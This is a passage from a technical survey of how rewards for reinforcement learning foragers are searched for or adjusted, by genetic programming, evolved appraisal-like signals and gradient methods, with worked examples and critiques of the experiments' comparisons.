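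Suppose one program in the population consists of only the first five instructions in the table. It returns 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. Two-valued food-based rewards like this one did fairly well in the exhaustive search. Suppose another program is "0, thirsty, 0.04, multiply, subtract", which returns −0.04 when the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise. Its agents get no reward for eating, so they learn to stay near the water and score badly.

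The search then selects parents, favouring programs with high fitness. It may occasionally select a weak program too, which keeps useful fragments in the population. If the search copies the last four instructions of the thirst program onto the end of the food program, the child is the nine-instruction program in the table. It combines the food reward with a thirst penalty of 0.04, the size that worked best in the exhaustive search, so its agents will probably eat more than those of either parent. A mutation could then change 0.04 to 0.4, a penalty large enough to keep agents at the water. Selection would tend to remove that version in the next generation.

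The search compares children only by their final scores, which makes it easy to apply but wasteful, because thousands of steps of experience produce a single number. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, call evolutionary searches "uninformed" for this reason. Their alternative uses an agent's experience to calculate how small changes in its reward would change its fitness, then adjusts the reward to raise fitness. In the hungry-thirsty world, they found rewards competitive with those from exhaustive search. Such methods adjust the numbers in a reward whose form is fixed, whereas genetic programming can also change the form.

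The designer defines the fitness score here. A later simulation, in Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), has no such score, and rewards evolve in a population of agents that are born and die.

### Evolved rewards against the exhaustive search

Niekum first gave the programs the same two inputs the exhaustive search had used, hunger and thirst. Agents with the best evolved reward ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward from the exhaustive search. He attributes this to evolution's finer choice of numbers, which was not limited to a short list of values.

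That must be nearly the whole explanation. Hunger and thirst are each either true or false, so a program that computes its reward from these two inputs alone can return at most four different values. Although Push can in principle express any computable function, PushGP was therefore searching for values to fill the same four-number table as Singh and colleagues. The finer choice of values could still matter, because scores in the earlier search peaked sharply around one thirst penalty, and the best penalty may have fallen between two that it tried.

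The comparison also depends on the agents. The retest by Booth and colleagues showed that changing the learning rate alone can reorder the rewards almost completely. A reward evolved for a particular Q-learning agent therefore has an advantage on that agent over a reward taken from another experiment, unless the two experiments' agents share all their settings.

Next, Niekum added the agent's x and y position as inputs, and evolution produced a slightly better reward. The food's corner changes from life to life, so position alone does not reveal where the food is. But food and water are in corners in every world, so a reward could, for instance, use position to make corners slightly more attractive to a hungry agent and save it from exploring the middle of the grid. Niekum does not print the evolved program, so this is only one way position might have helped.

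The gain from position matters more for the method than the gain from finer numbers. With the two extra inputs, the table has 144 entries, too many for exhaustive search, but PushGP still found a reward at least as good as before. This supports Niekum's claim that evolution can pick out a problem's useful features when searching a very large set of rewards, although the gain from position was small.

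### Progress by generation and irrelevant inputs

Niekum also plotted the fitness of the best reward found so far against the number of generations. The four-input search lagged behind the two-input search until around the tenth generation, then overtook it. More inputs allow a better reward, but they make a good one harder to find at first because random programs have more ways to go wrong.

Each of the ten generations requires simulating many lives for every program. With a population of 324 programs, ten generations would take as many evaluations as the exhaustive search of 3,240 rewards, so genetic programming does not clearly save computation when there are two inputs. Its advantage is that the computation need not multiply with each added input.

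To test this, Niekum gave the programs irrelevant inputs, which he calls distractors. Each distractor was a random whole number from 0 to 4. He added two in one test and four in another. In a table with an entry for every combination of inputs, two distractors would multiply the number of entries by 25, and four by 625. The evolutionary search slowed relatively little in both tests. Niekum concludes that it quickly learned to ignore the distractors and suggests that such methods may work well on larger problems with many variables.

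Selection should tend to remove programs that rely heavily on a distractor, because the distractor adds noise to the reward. Suppose a program adds 0.1 times a distractor to the reward, and the distractor takes a new random value at each step. The reward then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Q-learning averages over recent experience, but with a learning rate of 0.1, a fluctuation of about 0.03 remains in the Q-values. This is almost as large as the thirst penalty of 0.04, so the agent will often misjudge which action is better.

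Selection is less likely to remove a weak dependence on a distractor. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the remaining fluctuation is only about 0.003, and the distractor would mainly add its average, 0.02, to every reward. Some of the final programs may therefore still contain distractors that do little harm. The steady progress shows that the search worked despite irrelevant inputs, but not that the evolved rewards ignore them.

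A problem made large by irrelevant inputs is also relatively easy, because a good program can leave them out. A harder task might have dozens of inputs that all matter and affect one another, and each simulated life would take longer. The hungry-thirsty experiments do not test such a task. Niekum deliberately chose a small world to make the method and the evolved rewards easier to analyse.

### Where a reward search helps most

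Niekum and colleagues suggest that searching for a reward might be particularly useful when agents face a distribution of environments, live in an environment that changes over time, or have short lives. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, writes in his entry for the 2010 article that the evolved rewards brought a statistically significant improvement, but that it seemed slight when the world stayed the same and larger when the world changed or the agents had short lives.

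One would expect this pattern if the evolved reward mainly speeds up learning. Suppose agents with an evolved reward start eating regularly after 5,000 steps, agents with the food reward need 15,000, and both then eat at the same rate. In a life of 75,000 steps, the first group eats regularly for 70,000 steps, 17 per cent more than the second group's 60,000. In a life of 20,000 steps, the first group eats regularly for 15,000 steps and the second for 5,000, so the first group eats three times as much.

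A change in the world has a similar effect. If food and water moved every 25,000 steps and the agents had to relearn the route each time, the faster learners would eat for 20,000 steps between moves and the slower ones for 10,000. The faster learners would keep eating twice as much however long the agents lived. A move also makes old Q-values misleading, while a reward that does not depend on a specific location stays useful.

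An agent could have thousands of steps between such moves to relearn the route, whereas the memoryless bird would have to use what it found a few steps ago. A large gain in changing worlds is therefore still a gain in learning speed.

The worlds also need to vary because, if every agent lived in the same one, the designer could let one agent learn the route and copy its Q-values to the others. Passing on the reward is better when the route differs from life to life but agents always need to drink before eating. Niekum hopes that rewards that capture such common features could eventually help agents identify reusable skills or transfer what they have learned to new tasks.

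### Does the evolved reward replace the food reward?

Accounts differ on whether the evolved reward is added to the usual reward or replaces it. Langdon describes the evolved program as a "shaping" function added to the usual reward. Niekum describes a search for alternative rewards and contrasts them with shaping, which an agent can "learn away". He wants a reward that defines a new problem, easier than the original but with a closely related solution. His abstract compares agents using the evolved rewards with agents using the fitness-based reward, which fits replacement better than addition.

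In this world, the choice matters less than it might seem. The food reward of 1 or 0 depends only on hunger, which the program can read as an input, so any reward that a program could supply by itself can also be produced by adding a suitable program to the food reward. The added program would produce the reward in the table above if it returned −0.5, plus 0.49 if the agent is hungry, minus 0.04 if it is thirsty.

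The two versions differ in where the search begins. If the program's output is added to the food reward, a program that always returns zero produces the ordinary food-reward agent, so the search starts near a sensible reward. If the output replaces the food reward, most random programs in the first generation give agents no particular reason to eat.

The word "shaping" can also mislead here, because a program that adds an arbitrary number in each state can change the best policy, even though the food reward is still part of the sum. Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy. Researchers still use genetic programming to evolve additional rewards, as in *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology. The thesis warns that badly designed rewards can lead agents to exploit the reward or fail to learn.

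### The risk of overfitting

A search over almost any possible reward can find one that works only in the worlds where it was scored. This can easily happen when the reward depends on the agent's position. For example, if x and y range from 0 to 5, a program that returns 0.01(x + y) gives its agents 0.10 per step in one corner of the grid and less everywhere else. This reward helps agents find the food if it is in that corner. Otherwise, they may stay in the corner and collect the reward without eating.

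Niekum's main protection is to measure fitness over a distribution of worlds. Each corner holds the food in only three of the twelve possible placements, so a program that favours one corner would score badly if the search tested it in enough worlds. With five random worlds, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one corner never holds the food, and a program could gain from steering agents away from it. Drawing new worlds in each generation would make that advantage temporary.

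The hungry-thirsty world has only twelve placements, so a search can cover them all and leave no unfamiliar placement in which the reward could fail. This makes it a poor test of whether the reward generalises. A stricter test would evolve rewards on eight placements and score them on the other four, or move the food away from the corners. Niekum's abstract reports no test on worlds held back from the search. The closest thing to one in this series is Sorg's exchange of rewards between the dark room and the wind, which used rewards with only three adjustable weights.

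Chance can also mislead the search even when the worlds are representative. An agent's score depends on its random initial Q-values, failed moves and exploratory actions, so a mediocre program sometimes gets a lucky set of lives. If 1,000 programs are equally good and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the highest score will on average be about 3 per cent above the true value. Niekum's progress curves show the best reward so far, so they can only rise or stay level, and part of any rise may come from luck. Rerunning the winning program on fresh lives would remove the bias. Luck is less likely to explain why the four-input search overtook the two-input search, because both curves benefit from it.

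The distractors offer an indirect check on whether PushGP was mostly fitting noise, since inputs that are pure noise should have given it more opportunities to do so. But fitting noise can also raise the best measured score, so a progress curve cannot reveal it. Only testing on new lives can distinguish a program that exploits an accidental pattern in a distractor from one that encodes a better reward.

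None of these checks covers worlds that the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe this problem for rewards written by people. A designer checks that a reward produces the right behaviour in some training scenarios, but the agent later meets a new type of terrain where the same reward produces the wrong behaviour. They propose that the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenarios, rather than as a complete statement of the goal. An evolved reward needs at least as much caution, because PushGP selects programs only for the meals they produced in the simulated worlds. If water stopped being necessary, an agent with a thirst penalty would still have a reason to drink.

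## Genetic programming with visit counts and learning signals as ingredients

Niekum's programs computed rewards from the agent's current hunger, thirst and position, so those rewards could not depend on where the agent had already looked. Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva let their search use quantities that depend on the agent's past, such as how often it has visited a state. They also wanted to know whether the signals that help a forager resemble emotions.

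### Four terms modelled on emotional appraisal

According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise when a person evaluates aspects of a situation, such as how new it is or whether it can be controlled. On this view, emotions are useful because they add to what the senses provide. People with damage to the brain regions that process emotion have trouble planning and learning to avoid unpleasant things.

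The Lisbon group began in 2011 with rewards designed by hand. In *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) turned four dimensions common in appraisal theories into reward terms, each evaluating one aspect of the agent's history with its environment. They optimised the relative weights of these terms for agents foraging in several worlds that the agents could perceive only in part. Agents with the optimised weights did better than agents with an ordinary goal-based reward, particularly where limited perception hindered them.

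Singh and colleagues had tested the inverse-recency term in the same way. Such an experiment can show that terms borrowed from appraisal theory help a forager, but not that they help more than other terms would, because the search included no others.

### The ingredients and the worlds

To widen the choice of reward functions, the group turned to genetic programming, following Niekum, Barto and Spector. Evolution could combine ingredients such as the number of visits to a state, the learned value of an action and the perceived distance to an estimated goal into a reward function. *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016) summarises the study, which the group first published in full in 2014.

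As in Niekum's search, mutation and crossover produce new rewards in each generation. A reward's fitness is the total prey its agents capture in a set of foraging worlds. The agents learn a model and plan with prioritised sweeping, a method that saves computation by first updating the states whose values are likely to change most.

One of the worlds is the hungry-thirsty world, with all possible placements of food and water. In another, the value of the prey depends on the season, which the agent cannot influence, so an agent that averages its experience over the seasons will overrate some prey and underrate others at any given time.

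A third world has a fence that blocks the agent only when it moves upward from one square. The first crossing takes one try, the second takes two, and so on up to a maximum of thirty. The first thirty crossings take an average of 15.5 tries (465 in total), but every later crossing takes thirty. After thirty crossings, an agent that relies on its average experience will expect the next one to take about half as many tries as it does.

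### Five signals

Sequeira and colleagues analysed the structure of the most successful rewards and extracted five signals. The formulas in the table are the simplest that fit the descriptions of these signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | the estimated designer reward for an action in a state | r(s, a) |
| Value | the estimated long-term value of the action | Q(s, a) |
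| Advantage | how good the action is compared with the best one available | Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b) |
| Predictability | the probability of reaching a particular next state | T(s′ \| s, a) |
| Novelty | a negative measure of how new the state is | n(s), the number of visits |

The first signal is the agent's estimate of the designer reward. The other four do not refer to food or to any particular world, and most reinforcement learning agents already store the information needed to compute them.

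The perceived distance to a goal is not among the five, although the search could use it. The value signal may have made it redundant. Discounting reduces a meal's value with every step of distance, so an agent with good value estimates already has a measure of how far away its food is.

How useful the value signal is depends on its weight. Suppose a bird can see its food, each new worm appears five moves from the last, and the value estimates are correct for the food reward. If each meal is worth 1, standing next to an uneaten worm has a value of about 17.1. A bird rewarded with the value signal alone would collect about 16.9 per step by walking into the wall beside the worm without ever eating it, but an average of only 16.7 per step by eating it and travelling to the next. To make the bird eat, the reward for a meal would have to be about 1.5 times the weight on value. Several participants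 in Booth and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they rewarded good states without considering that an agent could stay in them.

The advantage signal has the opposite weakness, since for some agents it changes nothing. It is zero for the best action and negative for all others. Written out, it equals

r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b) − max Q(s, b),

which is the designer reward plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the estimated value of the state. If the agent plans without a depth limit, and its value estimates come from the same model and the food reward, the advantage signal produces the same ranking of actions as the food reward. So does any positive mixture of the two. The bird trapped in its empty corridor would stay trapped, because the signal inherits the error in its model. A bird that plans only one step ahead would benefit a great deal, but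 something else would first have to compute the values.

Predictability resembles the model-error penalty that led Sorg's birds around the dark room, but it can be low either because the agent's model is poor or because the outcome is random. If a move succeeds nine times out of ten and the model predicts that rate, Sorg's penalty stays close to zero. Predictability, however, is 0.9 when the move succeeds and 0.1 when it fails, so an agent rewarded for it has a reason to avoid the move even though its model is correct. Rewarding predictability could still help an agent whose worst predictions come from things it cannot see. It would do harm where the agent must make a risky but well-understood move to reach the best food.

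### What a visit count does when the food is hidden

Visit counts are the ingredient most like the inverse-recency term, since both record where the agent has been. A simple reward of this kind, made up here for illustration, is

r(s, a) = fed(s) − 0.1 n(s),

where fed(s) is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The memoryless bird in the three corridors shows what the count adds. With the food reward, it goes in and out of an empty corridor for the rest of its life. With this reward, each round trip adds one visit to the count of both squares on its route.

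The bird plans as if current rewards will last forever, so one extra visit lowers the value of staying on these squares by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. No plan for getting food can be worth more than 100, which is what the bird would earn by being satiated on every step. If the bird knows a way out, it therefore leaves by the time the counts of these two squares exceed those elsewhere by about ten, and usually sooner. It then builds up visits in another corridor until that one becomes unattractive too.

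A larger weight on the visit count would make the bird move on faster. In the limit, it would always go to the corridor end with the fewest visits. If it counts one visit per arrival and breaks ties by choosing the nearest end, it visits all three ends once before visiting any of them again. When all the counts are equal, the nearest end is the one it has just left, so it goes back in. The bird never finds the worm on this visit, because the worm is never in a corridor that the bird has just emptied or found empty.

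From one outer corridor to the other, such a bird makes two wasted moves and ten useful ones. In the long run it finds an average of 1.2 worms on the way, and eating them takes 1.2 steps. Its rate is 1.2/13.2, or about 0.091 worms per step:

| How the bird chooses where to look | Worms per step | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement (measured) | 0.0060 | 5% |
| Best food and inverse-recency reward (measured) | 0.0745 | 65% |
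| Always the least-visited end (calculated) | 0.091 | 79% |
| Always the end visited longest ago (calculated) | 0.111 | 96% |
| Perfect memory (calculated) | 0.115 | 100% |

The two middle calculations describe idealised birds, and an actual planner with a visit-count reward would fall short of them. For example, it would cross the halfway square of a corridor twice for every visit to the end, so the halfway square would become less attractive faster. The bird could balance the counts by staying longer at the end. Still, the calculation shows that visit counts can replace most of the missing memory in this world, even though they do not record when the last visit took place.

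Whether this works depends on how the reward varies with the count. With the linear penalty above, a place visited 100 times is 0.1 better than one visited 101 times. The difference between a new place and one visited once is the same, so the bird keeps moving for life. A fading bonus like Kolter and Ng's would lose this effect. Genetic programming can try both forms, whereas a researcher who supplies a finished visit-count term has to choose between them in advance.

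### From foraging to Pac-Man

Rewards evolved in a few small worlds may contain signals that are useful only there. Sequeira and colleagues therefore tested the five signals in environments modelled on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats what lies there and avoids ghosts. These environments are considerably larger and more complex than the foraging worlds. In some of them, a "keeper" ghost makes it hard to reach the central square, which the agent must reach in most scenarios.

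For this test the researchers made every reward a weighted sum of the five signals instead of evolving programs, and used a simple search that sampled the weights uniformly. The set of such sums is much smaller than the set of possible programs. Five values for each weight, for instance, would give 3,125 combinations, about as many as Singh and colleagues tried in the hungry-thirsty world. According to Sequeira and colleagues, the signals were more informative than the game's own reward and reduced the effect of the agent's limited perception.

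The weighted sums include the game's reward by itself, so the important result is that some of the others did better. This is good evidence that the signals are useful outside the foraging worlds where they evolved, which had nothing like ghosts or a maze.

The test is easier to pass than Sorg's exchange of rewards between the dark room and the wind. Sorg moved finished rewards to a new world with their weights unchanged, whereas in Pac-Man the search could find new weights and only the list of ingredients transferred. A designer with a new task would still have to simulate many lifetimes to learn how much, if at all, novelty or predictability should count. The comparison with the game's reward also doesn't rule out that five other signals computed from the agent's counts and values might have helped just as much. A search that could use both sets would show which signals it selects.

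### Do the signals amount to emotional appraisal?

Sequeira and colleagues end the study by comparing the five signals with the major dimensions of appraisal listed by the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and a social dimension. They find that the signals' properties and dynamics "can be related to" how people and animals evaluate their surroundings. They conclude that appraisal may provide essential information to complement perception.

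Several features of the study support them. The search selected rewards only by how much prey they helped agents catch, and it had no information about psychology. Nor did it return every ingredient it was given, since it dropped distance to the goal, which would have fitted the motivational dimension well. The signals it kept were also useful in a second set of worlds, as one would expect of signals that evolution might build into an animal.

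However, the evolved signals resemble appraisal dimensions largely because of the choice of ingredients. A visit count is already close to a measure of novelty, and a learned value estimates how good something will turn out to be. Almost any useful signal the search built from these would have had a plausible counterpart in appraisal theory. The same researchers had also built rewards from appraisal dimensions before they ran this search, so they knew which resemblances to look for.

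The researchers relied on their own judgement twice more, when they reduced the evolved rewards to five signals and when they matched these signals to the dimensions. The dimensions are so broad that a signal can fit more than one. Predictability, for instance, could belong with novelty, because surprising events are hard to predict, or with power and coping, because an agent can control only what it can predict. The field had no agreed scheme for settling such cases. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey published in 2017, found no framework that connected the many existing models.

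A better test would add distractors like Niekum's. The search could have offered ingredients that an agent can easily record but that have no obvious emotional meaning, such as how many times it has turned left or whether the current step is odd or even, along with useful ones that are equally hard to match with an emotion. If the appraisal-like ingredients still performed best in most worlds, their resemblance to emotional appraisals would be evidence about what foragers need. Without such a test, a simpler explanation is that a learning agent has to estimate what is good, what will happen next and what it has already tried, and that both appraisal theory and reinforcement learning describe these estimates.

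The social dimension could not emerge in worlds with a single forager, and the group studied social rewards separately. In *Emerging Social Awareness*, Sequeira, Melo and colleagues extend internal rewards to several agents that learn together and share resources, with terms that reflect whether an agent is being considerate towards the others. In *The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning*, self-interested agents compete for limited resources and exchange social signals that alter how much reward they receive. The researchers vary the amount of resources to see how this changes the effect of the signals. In both studies they added the social ingredient by hand, as they had done with the four appraisal terms.

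Later work links reward and emotion in other ways. *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) starts from appraisal theory and defines its evaluations formally in terms of reward and learning, so the link is specified from the start rather than recognised afterwards. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, a neural network finds eight patterns in an agent's unlabelled experience. Human observers rated these patterns for pleasure, arousal and dominance, and their ratings agreed closely with one another and with findings from experimental psychology. Using outside raters is a clear improvement on researchers judging their own results. But the ratings can only show that a pattern looks like an emotion to people, and a forager might benefit just as much from a signal that does not.

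## Adjusting the reward during the agent's life, and whether the search effort is better spent elsewhere

Exhaustive search and genetic programming both evaluate a reward by running complete lives with it. Testing 100 pairs of weights for the bird with the hidden worm, each for 200 lives of 10,000 steps, would take 200 million simulated steps. That is a thousand times as many as the bird lives through in the longer of the two published evaluations. The search doesn't use the order of events within each life or the designer's exact knowledge of how the bird turns a reward into actions.

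In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use a method called Policy Gradient for Reward Design, which usually starts with the food reward and adjusts it after every step of a single life.

### From reward weights to action probabilities

The bird's reward is again a weighted sum of terms, r(s, a) = Σ θᵢ xᵢ(s, a), where xᵢ is the value of a term such as food or inverse recency and θᵢ is its weight. The bird plans a few steps ahead with this reward to compute a Q-value for each action.

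The earlier birds always took the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the same action on top, so it gives no hint about which way to move the weight. The new birds choose at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the Q-values:

P(a) = exp(τ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(τ Q(s, b)).

In the foraging experiments τ is 100, so the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose one action over another if its value is 0.01 higher, and about 22,000 times as likely if its value is 0.1 higher.

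The method also needs to know how each Q-value changes with each weight. Write G_d(s, a) for the slope of the d-step Q-value with respect to one weight, and x for the term that this weight multiplies. Then

G_d(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) G_{d−1}(s′, b∗), with G_0 = 0,

where b∗ is the action that the plan would take in s′. The formula has the same shape as the planning formula, with the term in place of the whole reward. G is simply the discounted amount of the term that the bird expects to collect by following its plan, so the planner can compute it along with the Q-values. If two actions tie for best, either will do as b∗.

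After taking action a, the bird computes

g = τ [ G(s, a) − Σ P(b) G(s, b) ],

which measures how strongly a higher weight would have favoured the action it took. It adds g to a fading record of its recent choices, z ← βz + g, and changes the weight by α × (designer reward) × z. Nothing changes on steps without food. When the bird eats, every weight moves in the direction that would have made its recent choices more likely.

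### A numerical example

Suppose a memoryless bird is on the halfway square of the top corridor, on its way out from an empty end. It looks only one step ahead, and the weight on the inverse-recency term is still zero. To keep the arithmetic short, it has only two actions, moving right to go back in and moving left to leave. It last moved right from this square 2 steps ago and left 20 steps ago, so the term is 0.5 for right and 0.95 for left. Both actions have a Q-value of zero and a probability of one half.

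Suppose the bird happens to leave. Then g = 100 × (0.95 − 0.725) = 22.5. The bird walks to the end of the middle corridor, where it eats a worm with its fifth action. With β = 0.9, the contribution from the choice to leave has by then decayed to 22.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 14.8. With α = 0.0005, this one choice raises the recency weight from 0 to about 0.007. The next time the bird is in the same position, leaving has a Q-value about 0.0033 higher than going back in, so the bird leaves with a probability of 58 per cent instead of 50.

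Planning strengthens this signal. If the bird looks two steps ahead with γ = 0.95, it might follow leaving with a move down, which it also last made 20 steps ago, giving G = 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1.85. After going back in, it would step out again, but it has only just made that move, so the second step adds nothing and G stays at 0.5. The difference between the two actions has tripled.

A single meal could mislead a bird by chance, so the method relies on averaging over many meals. Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum, if the model is fixed and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Their foraging birds mostly learn their models and use a constant α, so the proof does not cover those runs, and whether the method works there has to be tested by experiment.

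### Foraging with a changing reward

The experiments use the three corridors again, but one move in ten now fails and sends the bird in a random direction. The designer reward arrives when the bird eats, one step earlier than before, so a bird that can see the worm needs a planning depth of 7 instead of 8. A bird with depth 1 considers only the immediate reward. Since its reward directly determines its action probabilities, adjusting that reward amounts to adjusting the policy itself. At this depth the method is the same as OLPOMDP, an established policy-learning algorithm by Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter. (The conference paper calls this depth 0.)

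Sorg and colleagues compared two kinds of reward in a setting where the worm was visible. They ran the comparison over 5,000 steps and averaged the results across 130 lives. One reward was a table of 324 numbers, one for each combination of observation and action. The other had four terms: food, a constant, the time since the bird last visited the square, and the time since it last took the action there.

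The table eventually led to the best possible foraging at every depth. The four-term reward reached that level sooner at depths 4 to 6, because it had far fewer weights to learn, but it levelled off below the best rate at depths 1 to 3. At depth 7, the food reward was already as good as any other, and the bird needed only about 1,500 steps to learn an accurate model.

In the hidden-worm experiment, adjusting the four-term reward helped at every depth, but only slightly at depth 1. The results are averages over 260 lives of 5,000 steps each. The paper plots them as curves, all below 0.08 worms per step, and gives no totals. They cannot be compared directly with the 0.0745 that the bird with a fixed searched reward earned, because that bird's moves never failed and it lived forty times as long.

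Planning helped here even though the bird's model is wrong about the worm. The model is right about how to get from square to square, which is what the bird needs to reach a place it has neglected. When Sorg gave birds a model without the corridor walls, they could not plan such routes, so planning slowed them down, and the birds that adjusted their policy directly learned fastest.

The comparison with direct adjustment also depends on the choice of terms. The time since the bird last visited its current square is the same whichever action it takes, so this term cannot affect its choice at depth 1. Only the action-based term can, and it also rewards walking into walls. A direct method could have used the time since the last visit to each neighbouring square, without any planning. The experiment shows that planning makes better use of these four terms, but it does not test direct adjustment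 with terms chosen to suit it.

The food-reward birds in this experiment are harder to beat than the trapped bird in the earlier experiment. After 99 empty visits to a corridor, a bird that plans two steps ahead values going back in at about 0.95 × 0.01. That makes going back only 2.6 times as likely as any other action, so the bird soon wanders off. The gain from adjusting the reward therefore does not depend on comparison with a bird that can never leave its corridor.

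But the method still involves running many lives. Sorg and colleagues chose the best α and β for each depth after trying six values of β and values of α from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². The food-reward birds, which never adjust anything, got no comparable tuning. With the worm visible and the four-term reward, the best α ranged from 0.00005 at depth 7 to 0.01 at depth 1, a factor of 200. With the worm hidden, it stayed between 0.0005 and 0.0007, so a designer could have tuned α at one depth and used that value at the others.

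### Dabney and Barto's gradient over whole lives

The recursion above needs a planner to pass the slopes through. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that the method therefore adjusts the reward for a fixed planning procedure and does not apply to agents that learn their behaviour in other ways.

Dabney and Barto had worked out a gradient for one such agent in 2010. The agent uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each Q-value towards the values of the actions the agent tends to take next. The reward at one step changes a Q-value, which changes the agent's actions and other Q-values for the rest of its life. To find how the reward affects the total number of meals, the method records a whole life and works backwards from the last step to the first, much as programmers train neural networks that process sequences. It then adjusts the reward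 and starts a new life.

In the hungry-thirsty world, the method started from random rewards between −0.1 and 0 and took more than 100 lives, which the researchers say meant minutes of computing instead of hours. The result was almost as good as both the best reward from the exhaustive search and a handmade reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise. The handmade reward took no search, so the experiment is better evidence that the method is fast than that it is needed.

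The boxes world gave a clearer result after only 30 lives. In the test runs, agents with the learned reward ate 13,833 meals in total, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handmade one. The learned reward had specialised in some arrangements of the boxes. Its agents started eating early in those and did poorly in others, which raised the total but made the results more variable.

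If an agent never eats during its life, there is no gradient to follow. When this happened in the hungry-thirsty world, Dabney and Barto took a small random step. They also report that gradients tended to explode or vanish when propagated back through a long life, and that the search could get stuck at local optima. They did not test a world with hidden food.

### Does the reward search deserve its computing time?

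Adjusting the reward during the agent's life takes less computation than searching over thousands of lives, but it still takes some. The planner has to compute a slope for each weight as well as a Q-value, so the extra work grows in proportion to the number of weights. A food-reward agent could use that time to plan further ahead. In most of the comparisons so far, the agent with the new reward has benefited from computation that the food-reward agent did not get.

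Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) turn this objection into a test in *Strong Mitigation*. They call the earlier results "weak mitigation", meaning that a better reward exists, however much effort it takes to find. "Strong mitigation" requires the agent to find that reward within the same budget as the agent it is compared with. This test therefore counts the agent's own reward search against its budget, which the comparisons among the six agent types did not do.

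Let A(k) be a food-reward agent with settings k, such as its planning depth, and let N(k) be a nested agent that contains the same planner and also a second part that learns which reward to give it. For a budget B, strong mitigation requires

max { score of N(k) : cost of N(k) ≤ B } > max { score of A(k) : cost of A(k) ≤ B }.

In these experiments, the score is the average designer reward, and computation is measured in processor time per decision. The nested agent needs more time than its competitor at the same planning depth, so it typically has to achieve a higher score with a shallower plan.

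The part that chooses the internal reward receives the designer's reward, and Bratman and colleagues built it in several ways. One version used the gradient method above. Another, an algorithm called AtEase, chooses from a finite list of internal rewards and keeps each one for a while before evaluating it, because an early meal may result from where the previous reward led the agent.

### What the equal-time experiments found

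The first test used a five-by-three grid with three corridors and visible food. The end of each corridor held an endless supply of meals worth 0.01 each, and one corridor also held a meal worth 1, which reappeared in another corridor after the agent ate it. The agents lived for 20,000 steps, and their scores included the time they spent learning a reward. AtEase could choose from 125 combinations of weights on inverse recency, a visit count and the distance to the valuable food.

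When the computing budget was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the nested agents ate more than any food-reward agent that fit within it. With a larger budget, it was better to keep the food reward and have the agent plan further ahead. At a planning depth of 11, the food-reward agent behaved optimally, so no other reward could improve on it.

Other tests used planners that estimate an action's value by simulating many possible futures. In the taxi world, where an agent has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place, the nested agent learned which subgoal to reward in each situation.

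| World | Nested agent, model given | Nested agent, model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging grid with pits | better below about 8 ms | better at every setting tested |
| The same grid with dark rooms | better below about 2 ms | better at every setting tested |
| Taxi | better below about 4 ms | did not perform well |

According to Bratman and colleagues, the results with learned foraging models were better because the new rewards made the agents keep exploring, so they learned better models. More planning time cannot make up for a model built from too little experience. In the taxi world, the changing model may have misled the part that was learning to choose rewards.

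The largest test was the board game Othello, played against a fixed opponent. At the highest setting tested, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary agent with the same planner, but it still won more often than ordinary agents that took as much time. The standard board allows roughly 10²⁸ positions, so for most of the game an agent cannot plan to the end, and a designer cannot simply switch to a deep enough plan as in the small corridors.

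### Equal time without equal knowledge

These experiments answer the objection about computing time for several kinds of planner, but they do not give the competing agents the same information. In the five-by-three grid, the nested agent's reward can include the distance to the food. When the food is beyond the planning depth, a penalty for this distance still favors actions that bring the agent closer, while the food-reward agent rates all its actions equally. The designer could have given the food-reward agent the same information by adding a value for the state in which each plan ends.

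The Othello agents differ in a similar way. Over 30,000 games, the nested agent learns which squares are worth holding. The ordinary agent plans each move with the same fixed reward and carries nothing over between games, so most of that experience doesn't help it. A stronger rival would spend its share of the time learning to evaluate positions.

In his thesis, Sorg used the gradient method in Othello to learn either a reward for positions all along the plan or a value for the final position only. The reward did better with plans of 16 moves. With plans of 2 moves, the freedom to reward earlier positions made little difference, and with plans of 32 moves, the best reward and the best final values he found did not differ significantly. Learning a reward was therefore a sound use of the effort, but only sometimes better than learning final values.

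The budget in the 2012 test also covers a single agent. Bratman and colleagues note that a search that takes a lot of computation can still be worthwhile if the designer uses its result for long enough. If the 200 million steps in the example at the start of this section produced a reward for 10,000 birds that each lived for 200,000 steps, the search would add only 10 per cent to the birds' combined 2 billion steps.

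### The untested rival: a small memory

None of the equal-time experiments hides the food. The dark rooms come closest, but they hide the agent's own position, and a good reward can train the agent to avoid them. The bird searching for a hidden worm can't avoid the missing information in a similar way.

More computing time would not help the food-reward bird in its original form, because it already plans until its values settle. If the test allowed only memoryless planners that differ in depth, a nested agent with the inverse-recency term would probably pass at any computing budget large enough to run it. Passing would be easy, because the designer could not use the extra time to give the bird the memory it lacks.

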